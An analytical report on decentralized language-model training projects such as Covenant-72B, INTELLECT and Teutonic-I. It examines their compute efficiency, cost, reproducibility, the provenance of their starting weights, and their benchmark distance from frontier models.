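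Despite high utilization, Covenant-72B's chips ran at about 24% of their rated speed even while they were training. During the 20 minutes of training in each round, a peer did about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 5.4 × 10¹⁴ per second for each of its eight chips. A B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per second for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. Sarfi and colleagues assume 40% of rated speed in their simulations and call it reasonable. Slow connections can't directly explain the shortfall, because peers didn't need to communicate during local training. Possible causes include inefficient software and a time window long enough for slower peers to finish.

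### Money

Evidence on cost is the weakest of the three. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* found that rigorous comparisons with centralized systems are still missing. A proper comparison would add up everything spent on a run, including discarded work, storage, validators and coordinating machines, and divide the total by the compute that went into the model. It would also give the price of renting a cluster for the same training.

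The published figures at least show how large a discount decentralized hardware would need. For Covenant-72B, idle time raised the hardware bill by about 6%, and rejected work raised it much more, because the network ran 44% more machines than contributed to the model. Together, these multiply the cost by about 1.5, so participants' chips would have to be about a third cheaper per hour than a data center's to break even, before counting any loss of quality. For Pluralis-8B, the 63% efficiency means that each unit of rated speed would have to be 37% cheaper.

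Such discounts are possible, since someone with an idle graphics card may only need to cover the electricity. Lidin and colleagues hope that decentralized training can pool "many lower-cost resources", but their run required B200s, which cloud companies also want. Owners of those chips have little reason to accept a third less than the market price, unless token rewards make up the difference. Epoch AI expects the largest AI companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centers.

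### How much of the shortfall the connections explain

At the scales tested, slow connections probably reduce decentralized projects' effective compute by less than a factor of two. If the formula's factor of 1.7 is right for Covenant-72B, its 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP were equivalent to about 2.8 × 10²³ in a data center. That would widen its compute gap to Grok 4 from about 1,000-fold to about 1,800-fold. Perfect connections would still leave the 1,000-fold gap, which comes from using too few chips for too little time.

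The connections probably don't explain why Covenant-72B has only a modest lead over the 7-billion-parameter DCLM model either. Even after dividing by 1.7, Covenant-72B had 2.5 times as much effective compute as the DCLM model. The choice of data and the use of only 1.1 trillion tokens to train so many parameters are more likely reasons. Epoch AI's rough estimate for INTELLECT-1 supports this, since it finds that model about equal to a centralized one that used similar compute.

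This conclusion would be wrong about the DCLM comparison if the true factor were near 9, the top of the range from the small SparseLoCo models. Covenant-72B would then have had less effective compute than the DCLM model, and its slow connections could explain all of its disappointing result. The 2-billion-parameter results make a factor that high unlikely, but nobody has measured the factor at 72 billion parameters. Sarfi and colleagues say an exact centralized comparison at this size would cost too much to be practical. A partial comparison that repeats the first tenth of the training in a data center would cost less than $200,000, at the rental price of $50 an hour per peer.

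## Check whether outsiders can reproduce the result

Nearly every score and loss figure for these models comes from their developers or from competitors. Only someone with no stake in a result can replicate it independently, and they can check it at three levels.

1. Run the published checkpoint. This takes the weights, the code that defines the model's layers, and the tokenizer, a file that gives each text token a number. With the wrong tokenizer, the numbers stand for the wrong pieces of text and the model produces nonsense.
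2. Repeat the benchmark scores. This also takes the test settings, such as the software version, the exact prompts and the number of solved examples.
3. Repeat the training. This takes the training data, code and settings, plus logs of the loss to compare with the new run.

Outsiders who get matching scores have confirmed how capable a model is, but not who trained it or how. Only the third level tests whether the published method produces such a model.

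The first two levels are cheap. At $50 an hour for a server with eight B200s, scoring even Covenant-72B on a few multiple-choice tests should cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Repeating its training would cost millions. Pluralis-8B's training would be much easier to repeat, because 64 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do the same amount of arithmetic in about two weeks.

Nobody can repeat a decentralized run exactly, since the same machines would have to join and leave at the same moments. An outsider could do a similar run and compare the losses, or retrain a short stretch between two saved checkpoints. For Covenant-72B, if someone had kept every packet that entered the model, an outsider could also apply them in order to the starting weights and should arrive at the published checkpoint. A match would confirm that the peers' updates built the model, but not which text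 they trained on. With about 17 packets of 2 gigabytes in each of 6,190 rounds, the archive would take up roughly 210 terabytes, and none appears to be public.

The table shows what outsiders have to work with, as of early October 2026.

| Model | To run it: weights and tokenizer | To repeat scores: test settings | To repeat training: data, code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Available | Available for Covenant AI's tests | Data and code available; full logs unconfirmed |
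| Consilience 40B | Available | Available for Covenant AI's tests | Code and dashboard available; exact data unconfirmed |
| Covenant-72B | Available | Mostly available | Main dataset and settings available; full logs unconfirmed |
| Pluralis-8B | No public weights found | Unconfirmed | Data, code and dashboard available |
| Teutonic-I | Weights only | Missing | Missing |

Nobody appears to have repeated the training of any of these models. In *INTELLECT-1 Release*, Prime Intellect announced that large-scale training "is no longer confined to large corporations". If an unconnected group repeated the run, that would be good evidence for the claim.

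Pluralis-8B is unusual because outsiders could repeat its training but can't test the finished model. Avraham and colleagues name the dataset and link to their code. The weights aren't public, which fits Pluralis's plan to keep the full model away from participants. But Pluralis's own servers saved checkpoints during the run, so the company could probably let an outside evaluator test the model without publishing it.

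### Teutonic-I's scores

Teutonic-I has the highest claimed scores of the five models, but outsiders have the least material for checking them. Dendrite Holdings reports an average of 62.28% on 11 tests, compared with 57.55% for Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many parameters. The table shows some of the results, including those from two tests that Covenant AI didn't use to evaluate its base model: GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500, which consists of 500 competition mathematics problems. Quasar 10B is a model by SILX AI, whose architecture Teutonic-I uses.

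| Test | Teutonic-I | Covenant-72B | Quasar 10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.29 | 67.11 | 49.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 63.82 | 56.83 | 41.89 |
| HellaSwag | 79.42 | 80.61 | 62.37 |
| GPQA | 33.98 | 30.03 | 25.84 |
| MATH-500 | 39.40 | 20.80 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 62.28 | 57.55 | 43.32 |

Teutonic-I beats Covenant-72B on every test except HellaSwag. MATH-500 alone accounts for more than a third of the difference between the averages.

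Dendrite Holdings acknowledges that nobody has independently reproduced the scores and that it hasn't published the prompts, the number of solved examples or the software configuration. The tokenizer files are missing too, so an outsider who downloads the weights can't run the model without guessing which tokenizer to use. Dendrite Holdings also doesn't name the 12 datasets used in the contest, and it documents no check for test questions in the training data.

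Many of the rivals' scores in Dendrite Holdings' comparison are probably copied from Covenant AI, which had already published results for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B on seven of the tests. Of these 21 scores, 20 match to two decimal places, and the other differs only by two swapped digits (77.37 and 77.73). Rerunning the tests with the same software could in principle give identical scores, but small numerical differences between chips often change a few answers. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, a single changed answer shifts the second decimal. Copying published scores is normal in a comparison table, but it adds no evidence that the results can be reproduced.

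### What winning a duel proves

Dendrite Holdings describes the duels in enough detail to follow. For each sequence of text, a program calculated how much the challenger improved on the champion:

$$d_i = \text{loss of champion on sequence } i - \text{loss of challenger on sequence } i$$

It then used a bootstrap to estimate how much of the average improvement could be luck. It drew a new random sample of the same size from the $d_i$, allowing repeats, and calculated the average. It did this 10,000 times and found the value that only 0.1% of the averages fell below. The challenger won if this value exceeded 0.0015.

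Suppose the program used 10,000 sequences, and the improvements averaged 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error would be 0.0006, and the lower bound would be about 0.002, which is enough for the challenger to win. If the average improvement were 0.003, the lower bound would be about 0.001, and the challenger would lose even though it was probably the better model.

Even if all 2,163 challengers had been no better than the threshold, only about two would have won by luck, so almost all of the 203 wins were real improvements. Contestants also couldn't prepare for particular sequences, because the program chose them using a code from the blockchain that depended on when a model was submitted. The organizers adjusted the mix of text during the contest, so the improvements can't simply be added up. If the mix had stayed the same, 191 wins would have lowered the loss by at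 least 0.29, equivalent to choosing among about 25% fewer equally likely tokens.

Dendrite Holdings describes the 191st champion, from 1 August, as the best checkpoint. Twelve later champions each beat their predecessor in a duel, so the organizers must have used some other standard. If they picked the checkpoint with the highest benchmark scores, those scores slightly overstate how good it is, because the top scorer among many similar models usually owes part of its lead to luck.

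A duel also can't show where an improvement came from, because contestants trained in private. Web data often contains benchmark questions, so a model could have memorized some by accident, and later champions would inherit anything an earlier one had memorized. Contestants had little reason to train on those questions deliberately, since they earned rewards for predicting the organizers' text.

### Where the contest's weights came from

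The greatest uncertainty about Teutonic-I is how capable the model already was when the contest began. Dendrite Holdings calls it a pretrained model but doesn't identify the starting weights on the model card. Several clues suggest they came from Qwen3.5, a family of models from Alibaba.

SILX AI built its own 10-billion-parameter model from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. According to SILX AI's *Quasar-10B*, the company copied the Qwen weights and replaced some of the attention layers, the parts of a model that let it use earlier tokens when predicting the next one. It trained the result on 10 billion tokens to imitate the original, then on another 20 billion in sequences of 2,097,152 tokens. Teutonic-I's configuration file also sets the maximum sequence length to 2,097,152, although the contest used sequences of only 2,048 tokens.

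A June contest entry published by azvast, *teutonic-5f1egixu-1781642698*, fits the same explanation. The model has the same dimensions as Teutonic-I, including 32 layers and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, and comes with a code file named for Qwen3.5.

These clues show that the architecture descends from Qwen3.5, but developers can copy an architecture and still start from random weights. SILX AI also describes its model as "fully linear", meaning that every layer uses a form of attention that takes less compute. Every fourth layer of Teutonic-I uses full attention, so the contest may have started from a different version.

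The MMLU score of 75 makes it hard to believe that the contest started from random weights. The slightly smaller DCLM model scored 63.7 after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. To reach 75 from random weights in 70 days, contestants would have needed much more training, much better data or another model to learn from. The contest more likely started with weights derived from Qwen3.5, though none of this proves it.

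Even then, the contest would have some value. In Dendrite Holdings' tests, Quasar 10B scored only 49.63 on MMLU and solved none of the MATH-500 problems, so SILX AI's changes seem to have damaged the model badly. If the contest started from that model, contestants raised its MMLU score by more than 25 points. But restoring knowledge that is still partly present in the weights is far easier than teaching it from scratch, and Alibaba would deserve much of the credit for the final score.

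Regardless of the starting weights, contestants could probably have used distillation, which means training a model on text that another model wrote or training it to match the other model's probabilities for each next token. Contestants chose their own data, and Dendrite Holdings mentions no ban on distillation. If Teutonic-I uses Qwen3.5's tokenizer, matching probabilities would be especially simple, because both models would assign probabilities to the same list of tokens.

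### How outsiders could settle it

An outsider could check whether Teutonic-I started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base without relying on the tokenizer, by comparing the two models' weights. Weight matrices from separately trained models have almost no correlation. A model that started from another's weights usually stays recognizably close to them, even after a lot of further training. The comparison would take little computing power, but nobody appears to have published one. It couldn't rule out distillation, which passes on abilities without copying weights.

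Anonymous analysts used this approach on another SILX AI model in August 2026. In *Quasar-230k*, they report that the company presented the model as a checkpoint from step 230,000 of a training run. They allege that it is actually inclusionAI's Ling-mini-base-2.0 with its weights shuffled, many of their signs flipped and a little noise added. After they undid the shuffling, about 95% of the values in the main layers matched Ling's exactly. They say the model produced gibberish when they ran it.

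A description published with a copy of the model, however, states that about 298 million Quasar-specific parameters were trained and affect the model's behavior, and that other parts of the model were modified. Those 298 million are less than 2% of the model's 17 billion parameters, and the description doesn't say where the rest came from. Nobody seems to have confirmed the analysts' findings, but the analysts published the files and checksums needed to check them.

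This dispute shows why a downloadable checkpoint and a step count aren't enough to establish that a training run took place. It concerns a different Bittensor subnet, so it isn't evidence of misconduct in the Teutonic contest.

### Updates since August

The tokenizer and test settings for Teutonic-I do not appear to have been published by early October. The most relevant new release is CortexLM's *Teutonic-1-Chat-Preview*, a chat model of about 9 billion parameters. CortexLM places it in the "Qwen3.5 text architecture lineage" and asks users to respect the terms of Alibaba's base model. This strengthens the case for a Qwen origin, although CortexLM doesn't explain exactly how its model relates to the contest's winner.

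CortexLM isn't an independent tester either, since it credits a training system it shares with Dendrite. It reports that the chat model scored 69.8 on MMLU-Pro and 88.6 on MATH-500, compared with 73.2 and 68.2 for Qwen3.5-9B. The chat model went through several further stages of training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics, so we can't tell from these results how good Teutonic-I was.

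Test settings can easily distort a comparison. CortexLM first published scores of about 21 and 20 for Qwen3.5-9B on the same two tests. It had used the wrong chat template and allowed too few tokens, so the software cut the model off while it was still reasoning. CortexLM corrected the scores on 1 September. The errors had lowered each score by about 50 points, and an outsider without the settings could not have found the cause.

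The name is also confusing. In the spring, TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* reported that "Teutonic-I" had finished training with 1 billion parameters and that training had started on "Teutonic-III", with 3.3 billion. The 8.6-billion-parameter model from the summer is a different model, so anyone who tests Teutonic-I should record exactly which files they used.

The next contest, Teutonic-II, should be easier to interpret. According to the copy of the model card posted by greyAll, the contest starts from random weights and its developers have published the starting checkpoint. Outsiders can therefore rule out inherited weights, though contestants could still use distillation.

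### What happened to Consilience

Covenant AI, a competitor, tested the published checkpoint of Consilience 40B, which scored 24.2 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. It did better on questions about everyday physical tasks (76.1 on PIQA, where guessing gives 50), so it had learned a good deal about ordinary language. But it scored only 55.8 on easy school science questions, compared with 71.8 for INTELLECT-1, which is a quarter of the size and used about a fifth of the compute.

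Covenant AI was promoting its own model, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. But the weights are public and the tests are standard, so Nous or anyone else could easily rerun them and expose an unfair result. Weak scores on several tests also make it unlikely that one bad setting explains the result.

Nous had planned to train Consilience on about 20 trillion tokens, but the tested checkpoint had been trained on only 1.2 trillion, or 6%. The full run would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as Covenant-72B. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well a finished Consilience could have performed. But the early stopping point doesn't fully explain the low score, because K2 scored 50.0 on MMLU after only 420 billion tokens, with a little over half the checkpoint's compute.

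Nous Research describes the run as the largest distributed pre-training run at the time, by both parameters and dataset size. It says the run verified that training over the internet works at that scale, and that Nous was now "moving from provability to performance". It doesn't mention benchmark scores or a final token count. Its next step was a series of small experiments to find a better mix of web text, code and mathematics, which suggests it considered the data a weakness.

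PsycheFoundation, the account that hosts the network's models, last updated its 40-billion-parameter checkpoints in August 2025. Its later uploads are 4-billion-parameter models whose names refer to different combinations of datasets. Nous doesn't appear to have announced that Consilience reached its target or to have released a later checkpoint, so it probably abandoned the run. However, the Covenant-72B paper still called the run ongoing in March 2026.

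Nous Research later used its Psyche network for post-training. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes training a chat model twice, once in a conventional cluster and once on 24 Psyche nodes, which processed an average of 144,000 tokens per second. Repeating a run is good practice, but this isn't independent replication because the same company did both runs. The two runs also used different optimizers, and neither trained a base model from scratch.

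### Tests by outsiders

As of early October 2026, no independent evaluator or public leaderboard appears to have published tests of these five models. The available scores come from the developers and their rivals. For example, Sarfi, who works at Covenant AI, and colleagues tested INTELLECT-1 to compare it with an early version of Covenant-72B.

Part of the reason may be that a convenient source of such tests has closed. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used to run standard benchmarks on open models that people submitted and list the scores on a leaderboard. It retired the leaderboard in March 2025, after INTELLECT-1 came out but before the other four models did. If an outside test was overlooked, it is most likely one of INTELLECT-1.

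Popularity hasn't made up for the lack of outside testing. One Consilience checkpoint had about 170,000 downloads, compared with 181 in a month for Teutonic-I, but automated systems account for many downloads, and few people who try a model publish careful measurements. A basic test costs little, so a project that wants its results confirmed could pay a university group to run one and agree in advance to publish the findings, whatever they are.

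Some Bittensor developers want to build checking into the contests. Feval, which runs subnet 47, has participants improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and commit to 10,000 results before they know which 320 the validators will recheck. If a participant invented 1% of the results, the chance that none of those would be among the 320 rechecked is 0.99³²⁰, or about 4%. Feval plans to use a Teutonic checkpoint later but hasn't published a test of Teutonic-I. Feval's validators earn money from the same network, so they would be a better check on individual cheating than on the network's own claims.

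Outsiders can't yet try to reproduce 0G Labs' results for its 107-billion-parameter model. In a March 2026 press release, the company promised to publish the weights, checkpoints and benchmark scores once it had retrained the model, but no finished version appears to have come out. The company also described the original research as peer-reviewed, but pointed to its publication on a preprint server, which posts papers without peer review. Even journal reviewers rarely rerun an experiment of this size.

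## Compare the models with the frontier

Even a correct score doesn't show how much of a model's ability its developers created. A project that starts from another company's model, rather than from random weights, inherits most of what that model can do, and a short period of further training may be enough to bring its scores near the frontier. Several of the best-known models from decentralized projects started from a large company's work.

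| Model | Starting model and its developer | Where the later training took place |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B, Alibaba | Answers on scattered machines, weight updates in a trusted cluster |
| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, Z.ai | One cluster of 512 H200s |
| Hermes 4 405B | Llama-3.1-405B, Meta | Conventional cluster |
| Hermes 4.3 | Seed-OSS-36B-Base, ByteDance | 24 nodes of Nous's Psyche network |
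| Dobby 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta | Unconfirmed |
| Dobby 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Meta | Unconfirmed |

### What INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 added

INTELLECT-2 gives the clearest measurement of what scattered machines can add, because its developers tested it alongside its starting model. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, report these scores:

| Test | Task | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
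|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Solve the next year's problems | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Solve programming contest problems | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

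The average gain is half a point. The largest gain, on AIME, equals only two-thirds of a problem, since AIME has 30 problems a year. Jaghouar and colleagues say that the model improved significantly on its training problems, and they attribute the drop on IFEval to training only on mathematics and code. They say the other gains were small because Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning.

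The training method makes it hard to improve a model that already does well. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and the training program compares each answer's score with the average for the group. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. When a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of such a useless group is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

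This is close to zero at *p* = 0.5 and 44% at *p* = 0.95. Starting from a strong model therefore wastes much of the work unless the developers find harder problems.

INTELLECT-3 improved more, but Prime Intellect trained it in a single cluster, so its gains aren't evidence for decentralized training. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base model. Prime Intellect's model scores 6 points higher on both years of AIME, 8 higher on LiveCodeBench v6 and MMLU-Pro, and about 1 higher on GPQA and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. These differences measure Prime Intellect's post-training against Z.ai's. The paper doesn't give the base model's own scores, so the comparison can't show how much ability the base model already had.

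INTELLECT-3 also learned from a third company's model, the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1. Before reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on about 217 billion tokens of example answers, and the two main sources include reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1.

Senghaas and colleagues describe INTELLECT-3 as "outperforming many larger frontier models". Their results table contains only open models, and one of them, DeepSeek v3.2, beats INTELLECT-3 on four of the six tests. The claim is reasonable for competition mathematics, where INTELLECT-3 scores higher than DeepSeek v3.2 on both years' tests.

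### Hermes and Dobby

Hermes 4.3 is a better test of decentralized post-training because the Psyche nodes updated its weights. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models* (2025) gives scores for the model Hermes 4.3 started from and for ByteDance's post-trained version of it. Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3* gives the scores after Nous's training.

| Test | ByteDance's base model | Hermes 4.3 | ByteDance's post-trained model |
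|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.9 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.1 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| BBH | 87.7 | 86.4 | Not given |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.7 | 65.5 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | Not given | 71.9 | 91.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Not given | 69.3 | 84.7 |

The base model already scored nearly as high on MMLU, BBH and SimpleQA. The large gains are on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where a model benefits from reasoning at length before it answers. ByteDance's model, built on the same base model, scored higher on every test in the table except MMLU, with a large lead in mathematics. The two companies may have used different test settings, so small differences mean little.

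ByteDance also did nearly all of the training. It trained the base model on 12 trillion tokens. Nous Research's post-training dataset for Hermes 4 had about 60 billion tokens, and the company describes the Hermes 4.3 run as twice as large, so its share is about 1% of the tokens.

Nous Research trained a second copy of Hermes 4.3 in a conventional cluster, and it scored lower than the Psyche version on all 12 tests that Nous reports. Nous calls this a "confirming signal" that Psyche can train production models. The result is good evidence that the network did no serious damage. But slow connections can't make a model better, and luck would not easily explain the Psyche version's 4.8-point lead on OpenBookQA, so the two runs must have differed in some other way that affected quality. The different optimizers are an obvious candidate. The comparison can't show how much the slow connections reduced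 quality, because the other difference could hide the loss.

*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes Nous's boldest comparison, calling the earlier Hermes 4 models "comparable to frontier systems". However, the largest of them was built on Llama-3.1-405B, according to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, so Meta had paid for its pre-training. Nous also advertises Hermes 4.3's top score on RefusalBench, its own test of how often a model answers requests that other models commonly refuse. Hermes 4.3 answered 74.6% of the questions and GPT-5 answered 11.3%, but a high score isn't evidence of greater ability.

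Sentient's Dobby models inherited nearly all of their benchmark performance from Meta's Llama models. *Dobby Mini Unhinged Plus Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card, compares Sentient's model with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR and BBH, the changes range from −2.3 to +1.6 points and average almost exactly zero. Sentient itself says that its models "retain the baseline performance" of Meta's. Sentient added a blunt tone and firm opinions in favor of crypto and personal freedom.

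The larger Dobby started from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In *Dobby Unhinged Llama 3.3 70B*, Sentient calls it the first model that is "community-owned, community-built, community-aligned, and community-controlled". "Community-built" is misleading because the model's general abilities came from Meta. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Meta trained the Llama model on more than 15 trillion tokens and reported scores of 86.0 on MMLU and 50.5 on GPQA Diamond.

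### The case for counting post-training

These projects deserve consideration even though they didn't start from random weights, because post-training has produced much of the recent progress in AI. On PostTrainBench, a benchmark Clark describes, four small base models average 7.5% across seven tests of mathematics, science, coding and other skills, while versions that their developers post-trained average 51.1%. Some of that gain comes from learning to answer in the right format, but a model that can't do this is of little use to most people.

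Generating answers for reinforcement learning also suits scattered machines, because it doesn't require fast links between servers and needs less memory than training. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used 44 servers to generate answers and 16 to update the weights. It also let up to eight successive versions of the model contribute to a single answer.

Jaghouar and colleagues argue that generation will take up a growing share of the work as problems get harder. The formula for useless groups supports this. If a model solves a problem only 1% of the time, 85% of its groups contain no correct answer, and the machines have to generate almost seven groups on average to get one that is useful for training.

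The arrangement has a bottleneck because every machine needs fresh weights. INTELLECT-2's servers took an average of 14 minutes to send 62 gigabytes of weights to all the nodes. At the same speed and precision, sending a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about five hours. INTELLECT-2's training nodes needed about 22 minutes per step, so at that pace the weights would arrive about 14 steps out of date. However, a larger model would also take longer per step, which would reduce the number of steps it falls behind, and developers could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights.

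The greater limitation is the supply of base models. Jaghouar and colleagues say that stronger improvements would probably need better base models, or better data and training problems. A network that only does post-training depends on companies such as Alibaba and Meta to keep publishing weights. Its ability to improve a strong model doesn't show that volunteers could have created one.

### The gap on a single index

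The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides the broadest comparison for models trained from random weights. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates from developers' reported scores that INTELLECT-1 would have an ECI of about 98.

INTELLECT-1 performs at about the level of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a coding model that Alibaba trained at around the same time with a similar amount of compute. Alibaba's model has less than a sixth as many parameters, so to use the same compute it would have trained on about 6.7 trillion tokens, compared with INTELLECT-1's 1 trillion. People who want to run a model would choose the smaller one.

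Frontier models score much higher. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) at 142.3. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists OpenAI's latest flagship at 167.

INTELLECT-1 came out at about the same time as o1, so the 44-point gap between them is the fairest measure of its distance from the frontier. By comparison, the frontier rose 16.5 points in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1. INTELLECT-1 is 69 points behind GPT-6 Astra, but that gap includes nearly two years of progress since INTELLECT-1 was finished.

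Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published an ECI score for Covenant-72B, which is much stronger than INTELLECT-1. The index therefore can't show whether decentralized training has gained on the frontier since 2024.

### The gap in months

Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had released 32 months earlier. The lag behind the frontier was longer, because GPT-4, a clearly stronger model, was already available when Meta released LLaMA-2-70B. Three years after GPT-4 came out, no decentralized project had trained a comparable model from random weights.

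Open-weight models in general are much closer to the frontier than the decentralized projects' models are. Epoch AI reportedly estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If that is even roughly right, openness explains little of the decentralized projects' lag, since companies that train in data centers release far stronger open-weight models.

Teutonic-I is the only later model that might have reduced the lag, but nobody has confirmed its scores, and its starting weights may have come from Alibaba. For post-trained models, a date comparison mostly measures the age of the base model. Hermes 4.3, for example, looks modern largely because ByteDance released its base model in August 2025.

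### Why MMLU no longer separates strong models

Promoters usually quote MMLU, which was a sensible choice in 2023. It still separates weak models well. Consilience scores 24, INTELLECT-1 33 and Covenant-72B 67. Among strong models, the scores are too close together to be useful.

Models with similar MMLU scores can differ greatly in capability. ByteDance's base model Seed1.6-Base scores 88.8 on MMLU, and Seed1.6-Thinking, a reasoning model from the same family, scores 90.6. On GPQA Diamond, they score 43.4 and 80.7.

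MMLU understates how far Covenant-72B is behind frontier models. Covenant-72B scores 67 and the frontier scores 90, but the gap is much larger on harder tests. Most MMLU questions test knowledge that any large model picks up from the web, so the ability to reason for a long time adds little. Some questions also have wrong or ambiguous answers, so the highest meaningful score is below 100, and strong models are already near it.

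### Harder tests, and which version of them

Scores on harder tests are comparable only if the developers ran the tests the same way. The Hugging Face page *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* reports that Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, scores about 44% on MMLU-Pro and 34% on GPQA when a program picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Google reports about 69% and 59% for the same model, 25 points higher on each test, because it let the model write out its reasoning first.

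Dendrite Holdings published GPQA scores for four decentralized models without naming the version, but it seems to have combined all three of the benchmark's question sets, as Hugging Face did for its leaderboard. The sets overlap and have 198 (GPQA Diamond), 448 and 546 questions, or 1,192 counting repeats. Covenant-72B's score of 30.03% matches 358 correct answers out of 1,192. The other scores in the row also correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, which would be very unlikely if the total were different. Hugging Face's version picked answers by probability, so the scores belong in the left-hand column below.

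| Model | GPQA, answer picked by probability | GPQA, answer written out |
|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B | 24.7 | Not given |
| INTELLECT-1 | 25.8 | Not given |
| Covenant-72B | 30.0 | Not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.0 | Not given |
| Teutonic-I (unconfirmed) | 34.0 | Not given |
| Gemma 4 E4B | About 34 | About 59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Not given | 50.5 |
| Hermes 4.3 | Not given | 65.5 |
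| INTELLECT-3 | Not given | 74.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Not given | 87.0 |

Guessing gives 25%, so INTELLECT-1 and Consilience show no measurable ability on this test. Covenant-72B scores a little above guessing. The standard error is about 2 points per score, so its result can't be distinguished from those of the two small models by Meta and Google. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the last model in the table, is an open model from Nvidia that scores 87.0, so the frontier is at least that high.

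Covenant-72B's 30 isn't directly comparable with that 87 because the methods differ. Covenant-72B would probably score higher if it could write out its reasoning, but is unlikely to gain as much as Gemma did, because Google trained Gemma to reason at length, while Covenant AI deliberately left reasoning examples out of its chat tuning.

The gap in mathematics is large for both versions of Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues report that the chat version scores 26.3 on MATH when given four solved examples. Dendrite Holdings reports a score of 20.8 for the base model on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Hermes 4.3 scores 93.8 on MATH-500.

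Light tuning doesn't explain most of that difference. ByteDance's base model scores 81.7 on MATH before any post-training. ByteDance mixed synthetic instruction data into its pre-training, but a version trained without it still scores 61.3, more than twice the score of Covenant-72B's chat version.

### Abilities without scores

The published results tables for INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I include no coding benchmarks and no agentic tests, in which a model must complete a long task using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies now compete on these abilities. In PostTrainBench, for example, coding agents get ten hours and one H100 to post-train a small model by themselves. The best agent in Clark's account, which used Anthropic's Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%.

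Covenant-72B very probably could not do such work. An agent's context has to hold its instructions, its earlier steps and the output of its tools. The network trained Covenant-72B on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and the chat tuning extended this to 8,192. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used sequences of up to about 98,000 tokens, and its software-engineering exercises allowed up to 200 turns. A conversation of that length would exceed Covenant-72B's limit long before the end. Teutonic-I's contest also used texts of only 2,048 tokens, so nobody knows how well that model handles longer ones.

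Even the post-trained models have gaps in their agentic test results. Senghaas and colleagues write that INTELLECT-3 beats much larger open models on "reasoning and agentic benchmarks", but all six tests in their results table require only a single answer or program. ByteDance did test its own post-trained version of the base model used for Hermes 4.3 as an agent, and that version completed 70.4% of the tasks in a simulated retail customer-service test.

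### A small open model as the rival

Supporters of decentralized training can reply that the frontier is the wrong comparison. Nobody should expect about 160 chips to match a data center with hundreds of thousands, and a model can be useful without being the best in the world. On this view, the right comparison is with a small open model that people can run themselves. That is a fair standard for the engineering, but accepting it means giving up any claim to rival the large laboratories.

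Covenant-72B doesn't do well by this standard either. Its chat version scores 40.9 on MMLU-Pro with written answers, compared with about 69 for Gemma 4 E4B. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.2 in CortexLM's tests. The other two models could reason at length before answering, which accounts for part of their lead, but they are also far cheaper to run. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, Covenant-72B's weights take up about 145 gigabytes, while a 9-billion-parameter model's weights take up about 18 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card.

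Llama-3.1-8B may have taken more compute to train than Covenant-72B, despite being much smaller. If Meta used 15 trillion tokens, as it did for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.5 times Covenant-72B's total. So it isn't surprising that the smaller model performs comparably. By training a small model for a long time, Meta also produced one that many more people can use.

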